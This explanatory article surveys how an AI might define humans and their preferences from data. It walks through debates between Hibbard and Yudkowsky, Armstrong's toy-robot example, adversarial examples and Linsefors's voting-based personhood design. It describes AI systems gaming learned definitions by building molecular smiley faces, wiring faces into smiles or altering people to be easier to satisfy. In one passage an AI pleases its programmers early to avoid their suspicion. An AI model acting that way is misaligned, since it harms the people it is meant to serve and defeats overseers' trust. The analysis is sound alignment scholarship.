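# Defining humans and their preferences for an AI by learning from data

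## Why does an AI need a definition of a human, and why is one hard to write?

Value specification is the task of stating what an artificial intelligence (AI) should pursue, precisely enough that pursuing it gives people what they want. It matters most for systems that act on their own and can have large effects, because such a system pursues the goal as its designers stated it, including any mistakes. Any goal that concerns people needs an account of what a person is and what people want, and short written accounts fail on unusual cases. Since the early 2000s, several researchers have therefore proposed that the system learn these concepts from data. It might learn from examples that people have labelled, or use a predictive model of people, which is a learned program that forecasts what people will do, say or choose.

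An AI told to "make humans happy" would have to interpret both "humans" and "happy". It is unclear whether "humans" includes an embryo, a patient who will never regain consciousness, or a copy of a mind running on a computer. "Happy" could mean a passing pleasure, a chemical state of the brain or a settled judgement that life is going well, and an AI would do quite different things to bring about each. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that the more cautious instruction "do not harm humans" is also ambiguous, in both "harm" and "humans". Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being. Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, writes that one way Asimov's laws can fail is that a robot may lack a correct definition of "human".

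People can use vague words because listeners fill the gaps with common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a "Golem Genie" that has the power to reshape the universe and takes every instruction literally. Told to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind capable of pleasure, each repeating its best experience without end. Present-day language models read ordinary instructions far less literally, but the example shows how a written definition could fail if nothing else guided the system.

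### From goals to numbers

Researchers often define a goal exactly with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome or history a number that the AI tries to make as large as possible. In Hibbard's example, a robot police officer watches a hitman aim a gun at a victim. The hitman and the victim may each end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine outcomes. Hibbard gives 1.0 to the outcome in which nobody is shot and 0.0 to the one in which both die. He gives 0.8 to the outcome in which the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, and 0.2 if the victim dies and the hitman is unhurt.

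The robot cannot be sure what will follow from its action, so it weights each outcome's number, u, by the probability, p, of that outcome and adds up the results:

expected utility of an action = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + p₉u₉

Hibbard supposes that if the robot shoots, there is a 70% chance that the hitman dies and the victim is unhurt, and that if it holds fire, there is a 70% chance that the victim dies and the hitman is unhurt. Once the less likely outcomes are included, the expected utility is 0.764 for shooting and 0.36 for holding fire, so the robot shoots.

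A utility function can express any preferences that are complete (for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). It can also handle conflicting rules by assigning a penalty to each breach. But someone must first define the outcomes. Hibbard can list "victim wounded" in a table, while the robot has only camera images and whatever it infers from them. Hibbard's formal agent knows the world through its history of actions and observations, and through an environment model, which is its learned account of the world that produces those observations. A utility function for "make humans happy" has to identify the humans in that model. The mathematics of utility doesn't provide a way to do this, so the AI needs a definition of a human.

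There are two broad ways to define a concept. A definition by description, which philosophers call "intensional", lists the features that members must have. For example, a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides. A definition by examples, which they call "extensional", points to members and non-members, as a parent teaches "dog" by pointing at dogs and the occasional cat. In machine learning, the examples come as annotated data, which are examples that people have labelled or judged, such as photographs marked "human" or "not human". A developer can use annotated data to build a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, as a mail filter separates spam from other messages.

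Classifiers are prone to errors under distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases they learned from and the cases they are later given. A classifier that learned "human" from photographs of standing adults may fail to recognize a baby under a blanket as human.

### The featherless biped and the toy robot

Philosophers have a poor record of defining concepts in words. For centuries, many took knowledge to be justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier produced cases of justified true belief that hardly anyone would call knowledge, and Muehlhauser and Helm recount that philosophers have since found new counterexamples to each repaired definition. In an ancient anecdote, a definition of "human" also meets a counterexample. Plato defined man as a featherless biped, Diogenes brought in a plucked chicken, and "with broad nails" was added to the definition.

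Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the patched definition in *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace*. "Thingspace", an idea Armstrong takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an abstract space in which each object's properties determine its position, so similar things are close together. Robins and sparrows are in the middle of the bird cluster, with penguins and ostriches further out. Defining a word means drawing a boundary in this space, and a good boundary passes between clusters.

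Armstrong then imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, dedicated to making humans happy. Its designers defined humans as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails, and happy humans as those who are smiling and have higher levels of serotonin, dopamine, oxytocin and endorphins. In the present world, almost all humans fit the first definition and almost everything that fits it is human. The definition of happiness is about as accurate.

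An AI that optimises for these definitions could satisfy them without making anyone happy. Armstrong's example is a tiny toy robot with a painted smile and some hormones around its processor, which would count as a happy human. A factory could presumably make a billion of these robots for less than it would cost to improve a billion lives, so an AI that maximised the number of "happy humans" would have a strong reason to build the factory.

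The designers' definitions distinguished well among actual things but were, in Armstrong's words, "terrible cuts in the space of potential things". No hormone-soaked smiling robots exist today, so the designers didn't think to rule them out. The more powerful the AI, the more potential things it can make actual, and the less useful the definition becomes. This distribution shift is worse than the ordinary kind because the AI itself causes it. Its search for easy ways to satisfy a definition leads straight to the cases the designers overlooked.

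An obvious response is to add clauses to the definition, such as one specifying that humans are made of living cells. Armstrong replies that this gives the AI an incentive to change what cells correspond to. A commenter on the essay suggested defining humans by ancestry, just as penguins are birds because they descend from birds. No AI can change the past, so a happy human would need an origin causally downstream from humans. Another commenter objected that an AI could still meet this requirement by making microscopic smiley faces whose exact shape depended on what humans are like. A stricter requirement of biological descent would at least exclude the toy robot, but it would not help define "happy".

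Armstrong prefers to define humans by examples. On this view, the category is simply the set of humans, and the AI should extend it to new cases much as people would, acting conservatively when the familiar human features don't all occur together.

### Why people cannot simply write their values down

Hibbard doubts that more careful designers could solve the problem by writing a longer, more thoughtful list of what people value. He bases this on Muehlhauser and Helm's survey of the psychological literature and singles out one experiment.

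In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. (Muehlhauser and Helm, and Hibbard after them, describe the participants as men, but 70 were women.) Each participant saw 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

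Most participants gave reasons. They noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when every form of detection is counted, including later interviews. Giving participants unlimited time to choose raised detection somewhat, but using less similar faces made no difference overall. Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped photographs found them as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Some explanations must have been invented, such as when a participant who had chosen a blonde woman gave dark hair as a reason.

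Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants were just too polite to mention the switch. A few of the explanations fit the original choice and not the photograph in the participant's hand, so some trace of the real reason occasionally survived.

The results of Johansson and colleagues cast doubt on self-reports, because people can invent a reason on the spot, believe it and state it with normal confidence. A written list of values consists of the same kind of self-report. However, quick judgements of strangers' faces are far from what people care about most, and the researchers drew no conclusion about the mechanism. The participants did choose, so the results don't imply that they had no preferences.

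Muehlhauser and Helm add evidence that human preferences are themselves inconsistent. People choose differently between the same options when the wording changes, and no single utility function over the options can reproduce this. The brain also seems to value options through more than one process, including a habitual one that repeats whatever worked before and a deliberate one that looks ahead to goals. When these processes favor different options, someone has to decide which one reflects the person's preferences.

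Hibbard bases his solution on a comparison with translation. Expert linguists tried for years to write rules for computer translation, but the results were not very accurate because language has too many special cases. Programs that learned statistically from large samples of real usage did better. Hibbard infers that statistical learning may likewise capture human values better than any rules people could write.

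The comparison with translation holds in an important respect. Fluent speakers cannot write out the full grammar of their language, yet they spot a bad sentence at once, and people may know their own values in a similar way. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Developers can score a translation program's output because competent translators broadly agree on what a good translation looks like, but people disagree about values, and there is no agreed set of correct answers. A translation program also leaves the language largely unchanged, whereas a powerful AI could change the people it was learning from. Hibbard also concedes that learning human values takes a powerful AI, which nobody can safely allow to act until it has those values.

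Muehlhauser and Helm start from the same psychology but argue against learning from cases. They argue that an AI might learn coincidental patterns from its examples, and that a superintelligent one would create circumstances that no example covers. They conclude that goals must be explicit to be safe, and recommend building on the values people would hold if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. They don't settle how to make those values explicit. Both sides accept that people cannot write down their present values, but they disagree about whether anyone can trust a learned substitute in situations its examples don't cover.

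Current practice leans away from exhaustive rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which describes the character the company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, generally favours judgement over strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for cases where errors would be very serious. It does not try to define words like "goodness", and asks that ethical terms carry whatever meaning they normally have in context.

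### Three problems in one

The instruction to make humans happy bundles together three problems that call for different remedies.

One difficulty is deciding who counts as a person. Hibbard avoids defining a human by having designers list the humans alive when the AI begins to act, but they must still decide how to handle children and people not yet born. Young children cannot evaluate possible futures, so their parents or guardians answer for them. People not yet born are a harder case. Without new names, the list would gradually stop matching the living population, but an AI free to add names could create new humans who were easy to please.

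An AI also needs to know what people prefer, which even a complete and correct list of humans would not include. Because people want incompatible things, someone must choose how to combine their preferences. Hibbard averages scores between 0 and 1, but admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding one person's numbers to another's.

The last question is whether the definition still holds once a powerful system acts on it. The toy robot is a failure of this kind, and the same could happen with real people. In 2001 Hibbard proposed rewarding an AI for recognising happiness in faces and voices, but later saw that such an AI might alter people so that they displayed more of it.

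Progress on one of these problems may not help with the others. A classifier that agreed with people about every human now alive would settle who counts as human in today's cases. But it would not show what those humans want, and it might still classify the toy robot as human.

### What researchers mean by "values"

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, often treats these questions as one under the word "values", and seldom defines the word. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 91% did not identify a particular group whose values the AI should follow. These figures are rough, because pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.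 The search also began from four well-known papers, mostly on training models with human feedback, which biases the sample towards preferences.

Another review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), examined 172 papers and also found that definitions of value alignment were "diverse and often shallow", and sometimes missing, even though its screening favoured papers that attempted one. Its search stopped at November 2023, so it misses the most recent work.

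Asking the public does not by itself make clear what human values are. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) examined an online exercise in which people voted on principles for an AI. The supposed shared values included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". They wanted a definition precise enough to judge a model's behaviour by, and took from the philosopher Charles Taylor the idea that values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and intimate, but only the intimacy counts as a value. Klingefjord and colleagues call even this definition "still rather vague".

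## Can a system learn to recognise human happiness from labelled examples?

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a short column in *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that simple machines learn to recognise human happiness from examples, and that more capable machines then use that happiness as their reward. He did not give an algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued against the proposal in emails, a book chapter and an essay between 2003 and 2008. Their exchange covers much of what can go wrong when a classifier defines an AI's goal, including one problem that would remain even if the classifier were perfect.

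Hibbard was dissatisfied with Asimov's laws because laws are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to use reinforcement learning to shape what the machine tries to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward.

Under the proposal, relatively simple machines would first learn to tell happiness from unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build this learned ability into more complex machines as their source of reward, positive when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so they could work towards it over the long term. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health and wealth. He warned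 against giving the machines any interests of their own and against simply maximising average happiness, which the death of an unhappy person would raise.

Hibbard's argument with Yudkowsky began in May 2003, when *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) accused the Singularity Institute of neglecting politics. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. In an email of 29 May, Hibbard drafted a regulation requiring any learning system above a certain computing power, which he guessed at 10^15 operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. "Human behavior experts" would train the system's happiness recogniser by supervised learning, that is, from labelled examples.

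This would define happiness by examples. The experts would label a limited number of cases, but the AI would apply what it learned from them to everything it could bring about.

### How many concepts fit the labels?

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* gives the fullest version of the objection, part of which is a count of possible concepts. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels. Each pixel is black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept such as "smile" either applies or doesn't apply to each possible image, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

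If images are only two pixels wide and two high, there are 16 possible images and 2^16, or 65,536, possible concepts. Suppose someone labels ten of the images. Each label eliminates half of the remaining concepts, which leaves 2^6, or 64. For any unlabelled image, 32 of these concepts include it and 32 exclude it, so the ten labels on their own provide no information about the other six images. Singling out one concept would require labels for all 16 images, or for all 2^65,536 images at the larger size.

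Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the concepts that fit its data over others. A child who has seen three dogs doesn't take "dog" to mean "one of these three animals". Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias, and that an AI's bias may not match what its designers had in mind.

For every concept, including those that classifiers learn well, astronomically many rules fit the labelled examples. A mail filter can still sort new messages, even though many rules fit the messages it learned from. The number of possible rules therefore doesn't show that a learned concept of happiness would go wrong. It does show that labels alone never determine how a system will classify new cases, so a designer can't verify this by checking only the labels.

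### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with two small datasets. An AI learns from three smiles, labelled positive, and eight other images, labelled negative. It later becomes a superintelligence and meets eleven new things. Two of these are molecular smiley faces, which are pictures of a smile on the scale of molecules. At least two rules fit all of the original labels:

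| Items | Label in training | Rule the designers want | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, 1 boat, 1 car | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 1 new smile | None | Positive | Positive |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | None | Negative | Negative |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | None | Negative | Positive |

A system that had learned the rival rule would pass any test the designers made from ordinary photographs. It would go wrong only once it could make molecular smiley faces. Like Armstrong's toy robots, these would presumably satisfy the definition using few resources.

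Adding molecular smiley faces to the negative examples would deal only with the case the designers had thought of. Yudkowsky argues that people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases a superintelligence could produce. He adds that the right label depends on what the label is for. Someone sorting paintings might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. People reject the molecular smiley face because they know that the AI is supposed to make people happy, and the photographs don't convey that purpose.

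People would agree about the molecular smiley face, but they disagreed about Yudkowsky's other main example, Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. An AI that had learned "living" and "dead" from pictures of people in ancient Greece would have no basis for deciding whether switching off her life support would be murder. No one in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that make her case hard would never have influenced how anyone there labelled a picture. The AI could still produce an answer, but it would come from the AI's inductive bias rather than the labellers' judgements.

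This example is a strong objection to a recogniser that engineers fix once and never change, as Hibbard proposed in 2001. It is a weaker objection to a system that can keep asking people, since people also had to argue about life support before they could form a view. By 2004 Hibbard had moved to a design in which the humans the AI recognises keep confirming or correcting its recogniser.

### The tank story

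Yudkowsky also tells a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network, a program with many numbers that training adjusts, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. They had 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, and used half of each for training. The network sorted the other half perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. It had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days.

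Yudkowsky cautioned that the story might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ on whose tanks they were, where the camera was, and whether the network had detected clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. None gives a first-hand source. The story most likely began at a talk in the early 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin stood up and said that a tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this.

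A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them, does have a source, but the researchers deliberately trained that network badly to see whether people would notice. The underlying problem, distribution shift, doesn't depend on either story. A good score on photographs that designers can collect today is little evidence that a classifier would correctly judge the things a superintelligence could build.

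### Would a more intelligent system make the mistake?

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence rewarded as Hibbard proposed would tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) made two main objections in *Reply to AIRisk*.

One of Hibbard's objections was that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with a particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. In an email of 15 June 2006, Hibbard gave evolution and the scientific method as other examples of reinforcement learning, and complained that he was being made to answer for the failure of an algorithm he had never endorsed. Yudkowsky had already replied, on 6 June, that the problem applies to supervised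 learning in general, and that Hibbard had not produced an algorithm that avoided it.

Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point, because the number of concepts doesn't depend on the algorithm. But Hibbard also asked him to show that reinforcement learning must fail at being intelligent or at being safe, and Yudkowsky never did. His argument shows that nothing guarantees a system will generalise correctly, which is weaker than showing that it won't.

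Hibbard's other objection was that the scenario contradicts itself, because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. In an email of 5 June, Hibbard had written that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it.

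Yudkowsky answered on 12 June by separating two abilities. Telling two images apart is trivial, since a program only has to compare their pixels. Classifying them as the designers intended is much harder, because the images don't contain the answer. If the army had wanted a weather detector and had used exactly the same photographs and labels, a network that learned to find tanks would have looked stupid. More computing power would not enable the network to determine which of the two its designers wanted.

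Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" described the goal better than "recognise accurately", but he thought a superintelligence could achieve it. He argued that people agree on classifications broadly enough to understand one another, and agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human. An intelligent system would learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as humans do. Yudkowsky had already objected that such an AI would need a recogniser for human agreement, which tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy.

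Each of them was right about a different part of the system. A superintelligence would very probably be able to predict what people would call happy, as Hibbard said. But in the 2001 proposal, its reward comes from a recogniser that simpler machines learned earlier and engineers then fixed in place, not from that prediction. An AI could correctly predict that people would reject its molecular smiley faces and still receive full reward for making them. Hibbard's reply works better for a design in which the reward comes from the system's best current account of human judgement, but he had not proposed that design in 2001.

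### What later classifiers have shown

The exchange conflated three ways the proposal could fail. The recogniser might misclassify things, as with the molecular smiley face. It might classify every facial expression correctly, but facial expressions might be the wrong target. Or it might correctly identify who is happy, and the AI might alter people so that the recogniser classifies them as happy. A more accurate recogniser would help only with misclassification, which is also the failure for which later machine learning has produced the most evidence.

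Much of this evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to people but have been altered to make a classifier get them wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes how they work. Training a neural network involves calculating how a small change to each of its adjustable numbers would affect its error. The same calculation, applied to the pixels of an image, gives the small change to each pixel that would increase the error most. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the network may confidently put it in an absurd category.

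Justin Gilmer and colleagues showed that a network can make such errors despite a near-perfect test score. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in a space with many dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary, which should have run between the spheres, was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres themselves. Random testing almost never finds those points, but a system that searches for them can.

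Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that some of these errors come from patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, such as pictures of birds that had been altered slightly so that another network classified them as bicycles, and that were then labelled as bicycles. The new network still did well on unaltered pictures, so it had learned real differences between birds and bicycles, though not the ones people use. This is close to what Yudkowsky described in 2006, since more than one concept fitted the labels and the network's inductive bias favoured one that people would not have chosen.

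Other results are more favourable to Hibbard. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained classifiers on the most damaging small alterations they could find, a method known as adversarial training. Fooling the resulting classifier of handwritten digits required changes that a person would also notice, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4, although some other kinds of attack still succeeded.

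Guy Gaziv and colleagues then used adversarial training on classifiers of photographs. When they altered a photograph enough to change how such a classifier labelled it, they often changed how people labelled it too, at least when people saw it for no more than 0.8 seconds. The alterations measured at most 30 on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. Adversarial training had apparently moved the classifiers' boundaries close to those of human vision.

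These findings bear on Yudkowsky's 2018 prediction that networks trained in the usual way would always contain errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the result from Gaziv and colleagues is a clue in Christiano's favour, though in 2024 it was perhaps still too early to say who was right.

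Even complete success on these tests would not solve the problem of the molecular smiley face. In adversarial training, the attacker may only make small changes to labelled photographs, and the trainer assumes the labels stay correct. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that a superintelligence rearranging the universe would not be limited to small changes, and that nobody has correct labels for everything it might produce. Asking people to label new cases as they arise would be slow and expensive, and might be unreliable, because the altered photographs that fooled the classifiers also fooled people.

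### Wired faces and altered people

Yudkowsky also considers a classifier that never makes a mistake, labelling as smiles exactly those facial expressions that Hibbard would. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it could build things molecule by molecule, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that the AI might please its programmers early on mainly to avoid raising their suspicions, since the few smiles it could earn from them would be trivial beside the number it could manufacture later.

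Hibbard meant the machines to recognise happiness, and regarded faces as evidence of it. However, the experts who label the examples see faces and hear voices, so they label outward signs. Adding body language, health and wealth to the reward would make it harder to satisfy with a fixed smile, but all of these can also fail to match how happy a person is.

Yudkowsky had made a similar point in May 2003, writing that a reward for happy faces and voices could be satisfied by "euphoride", evidently an imaginary pleasure drug, or by quintillions of microscopic mannequins. Hibbard quoted this message and replied that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world rather than simply chasing its immediate reward. In that model, human happiness goes with a loving family, good food, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He said that hearing happiness in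 his wife's voice was one of his own simple rewards, yet it never occurred to him to give her drugs or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard's example counts against his proposal. He would refuse the tape recording because he cares about his wife, and the sound matters to him as a sign of how she is. His proposal rewards the AI only for the recogniser's output. Hibbard thought that richer values would grow out of the simple ones in any truly intelligent AI, as a baby's love for its mother grows out of warmth and milk. That does seem to happen in people, but he didn't explain what would make it happen in a machine. A better model of the world could equally help the machine find easier ways to get its reward.

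The drug also raises a problem that the mannequins don't. A recogniser that classified a mannequin as happy would be wrong, but a person on a sufficiently good drug might really be happy, in which case classifying them as happy would be correct.

Nine years later, Hibbard (2012) conceded a general version of this problem in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. By 2008 he had changed the AI's goal from happiness to people's "long-term life satisfaction". He now acknowledged that the AI would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He presented this as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter had described in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011, and did not mention Yudkowsky's remark about the drug. He still rejected the claim about molecular smiley faces, but called it moot now that he had admitted the "true error".

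The concession is consistent with what Hibbard said about accuracy in 2006. An AI that made people easier to satisfy would not need to fool its recogniser, because the people would actually be satisfied. Yudkowsky was right that the proposal would go wrong, but the example he made famous was his weakest, because it depends on a particular mistake that a good enough classifier might avoid. Hibbard would have found the drug example harder to dismiss.

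A different rule for scoring outcomes could remove the incentive to alter people. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) has the AI judge possible futures by the values people hold now, so that it gains nothing by changing those values later. This leaves open how much people's values may properly change, as they do over any lifetime. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) fully agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that nobody should use AI to engineer human preferences, but he was interested in how people today would rate a future in which their own values had changed.

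## How should a learned definition handle cases its examples never covered?

A powerful AI would sooner or later meet or create things that nobody had labelled. As the counting argument showed, the labels alone don't determine how to classify those cases. Researchers have looked for an answer in the judgement of those the AI already recognises as people, in descent from people alive today, in a search for the different concepts that fit the examples, and in a procedure with a guarantee against error.

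### Asking those already recognised

Three years after proposing a fixed recogniser, Hibbard replaced it with one that keeps learning. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), he reasoned that the world would go on changing, especially once machines became intelligent, so it would be safer for the AI to keep updating its idea of humans and their happiness.

Hibbard's design has two sets of learning processes. The recognition processes learn to identify humans and tell whether they are happy, and are rewarded when the humans they currently recognise agree with them. The behaviour processes learn how to act, and are rewarded when the humans that the recognition processes have identified are happy. An AI that started by recognising ordinary adults might ask them about a newborn baby, learn that it is human, and from then on count the baby's happiness too.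 Hibbard compares this with people, who get much of their own reward from other people's expressions and never stop learning to read them.

He also adjusted the rewards to prevent some obvious abuses. The AI would give unhappiness more weight than happiness, so it would focus on the people who most needed help. It would keep counting people after they died, giving them the lowest possible score, so that it gained nothing from the death of an unhappy person.

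In an email to Yudkowsky on 15 June 2006, Hibbard said he had changed his mind because people might be happier if they could take on new physical forms. An AI with a fixed recogniser would have to modify or replace itself before it could recognise them afterwards, so it seemed simpler to him to build an AI that kept learning.

Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs, because the AI might mistake his molecular speakers for humans expressing agreement. His objection is fair, but a fixed recogniser that misses babies will always miss them, whereas the adults in Hibbard's later design can correct the error. Their corrections help only while the AI is still listening to real people. Once it counts a molecular speaker as human, that speaker's approval becomes a reason to count more of them as human. The behaviour processes would also earn more reward if the AI counted easily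 pleased things as human. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and that making safety "more likely" was about the best anyone could hope for.

Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, developed a similar idea in *Extensive and Reflexive Personhood Definition* (2017). The category here is "person", meaning anyone who matters morally, and the design works as follows:

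1. Designers build in a rough idea of a person as something best modelled as an agent with beliefs and preferences. All persons fit this description, but so do some other things.
2. They build in the assumption that persons are better than chance at detecting other persons.
3. They supply a starting detector, such as a program that recognises human faces, or one particular person whom the AI can question.
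4. The AI asks the persons it has found who else is a person, and admits those whom most of them accept.
5. The AI's goal is to satisfy the combined preferences of all persons, which gives it a reason to keep looking for more of them.

The category would start with humans, and might grow to include aliens, minds running on computers or some animals. Designers wouldn't have to settle this in advance, and people could teach the AI a concept that they recognise but can't define. Animals outside the category could still benefit, because the AI would act on persons' wishes about how animals should be treated. However, the examples are never complete, so the AI needs new labels for as long as it operates.

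The assumption in step 2 can help a lot if voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose 101 people vote on a new case, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, a calculation that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. But if all 101 follow the same leader, who also has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

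Linsefors called the design naive and described two ways in which it could fail. In both, a group votes as a block.

One case the examples might not cover is a small cult whose members believe that only they are real people. People disagree about who else is a person, so an AI may try to settle the question by looking for a group whose members agree. Humanity as a whole doesn't meet this test, but the cult does, because every member accepts all the others as people and rejects everyone else. The AI might therefore conclude that the cult's members are the only people.

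Someone could also manipulate the definition deliberately by writing many simple programs that share their opinions, then convincing the AI that the programs are persons. Suppose the AI recognises 100 people, and 30 of them form a faction. The faction writes 60 programs that always vote with it, and persuades 21 other people that the programs are persons. Together they have 51 of the 100 votes, enough to get the programs recognised. The faction now controls 90 of 160 votes, so it can admit as many more programs as it likes without its allies' help. If the rules allow voters to expel members, it can also expel the other 70 people.

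The faction doesn't need all sixty programs. If the programs enter one at a time, it needs 21 allies to admit the first and 11 to admit the twenty-first. Once 41 are in, it holds 71 of 141 votes and needs no allies.

Requiring a two-thirds majority would make this harder without preventing it. The faction would need 37 allies at the start, and it couldn't win a vote without allies until it had 110 programs. A higher threshold would also delay the admission of those who deserve it, and Linsefors thought people had already been "embarrassingly slow" to accept that all humans are persons. The AI could count identical programs as a single voter, but the faction could make each one slightly different. Restricting the vote to the original humans would exclude the programs, but it would also exclude everyone else who came later.

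### Descent from people alive today

Designers can define humans by descent, which doesn't require a vote. They pick a date, such as today, when genetic engineering of humans is still rare. Everyone who is genetically human on that date counts as human, and so do their descendants by natural reproduction, as long as nobody has tampered with them since conception.

The difficulties begin with reproduction, because one fertilised egg doesn't always produce one person:

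| Case | What happens | New people, counting fertilised eggs | New people, by ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | One fertilised egg splits into two embryos | 2 parents' egg and sperm, 1 person | 2 |
| Chimera | Two embryos merge and grow into one body | 2 | 1 |
| Clone | A donor's DNA develops in an egg without fertilisation | 0 | 1 |
| Molar pregnancy | A faulty fertilised egg grows into abnormal placental tissue | 1 | 0 |

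Counting distinct genomes gives the same four wrong answers. A genetic rule must also exclude skin cells and amputated limbs, which are human tissue but not humans. Requiring "natural reproduction" would exclude children born in future through in vitro fertilisation. The designers would have to widen the phrase to include these children without also including whatever an AI might grow in a laboratory.

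Designers could fix the cases in the table by counting living brains instead of eggs. These cases are rare and doctors understand them well, so they aren't a serious objection to the whole approach. The ban on tampering is much harder to write, because it has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. An AI could exploit a ban that is too loose by altering people until they were easy to satisfy, but under one that is too strict, a child whose doctors had corrected a genetic disease might not count as human.

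A simpler version counts only the people alive on the chosen date and relies on them to care about their descendants. Hibbard's definition does this by listing the humans alive when the AI begins to act. The AI still has to work out that an old woman is the same person as a child on the list, and that her clone is not. People born later would not count in their own right, so the AI would look after them only as far as the people on the list wanted it to.

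Defining a category by descent works better for birds than for future humans. As a commenter on *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* pointed out, people can describe how birds originated, and no AI could have intervened in their evolution. Future generations will grow up in a world that AI has helped to shape. A definition by descent also excludes aliens and any mind that began on a computer, however much like a person it is. That may be acceptable for the word "human", but Linsefors wanted to leave those cases open.

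### Extending a concept when its features come apart

Armstrong's toy robot exploited a bad written definition. *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* also describes a problem for a system that has no written definition and learns whatever categories fit the things around it. These natural categories depend on what exists, so anyone with enough power to create new things can change the categories.

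Armstrong first imagines someone who wants penguins to stop being birds. Genetic engineers create "panguens", a large group of animals that live in cold climates, waddle on land and swim well. Most panguens are mammals, some lay eggs, and all of them can breed with penguins, so there are many species in between. Anyone who then sorted the world's animals by similarity would group penguins with panguens.

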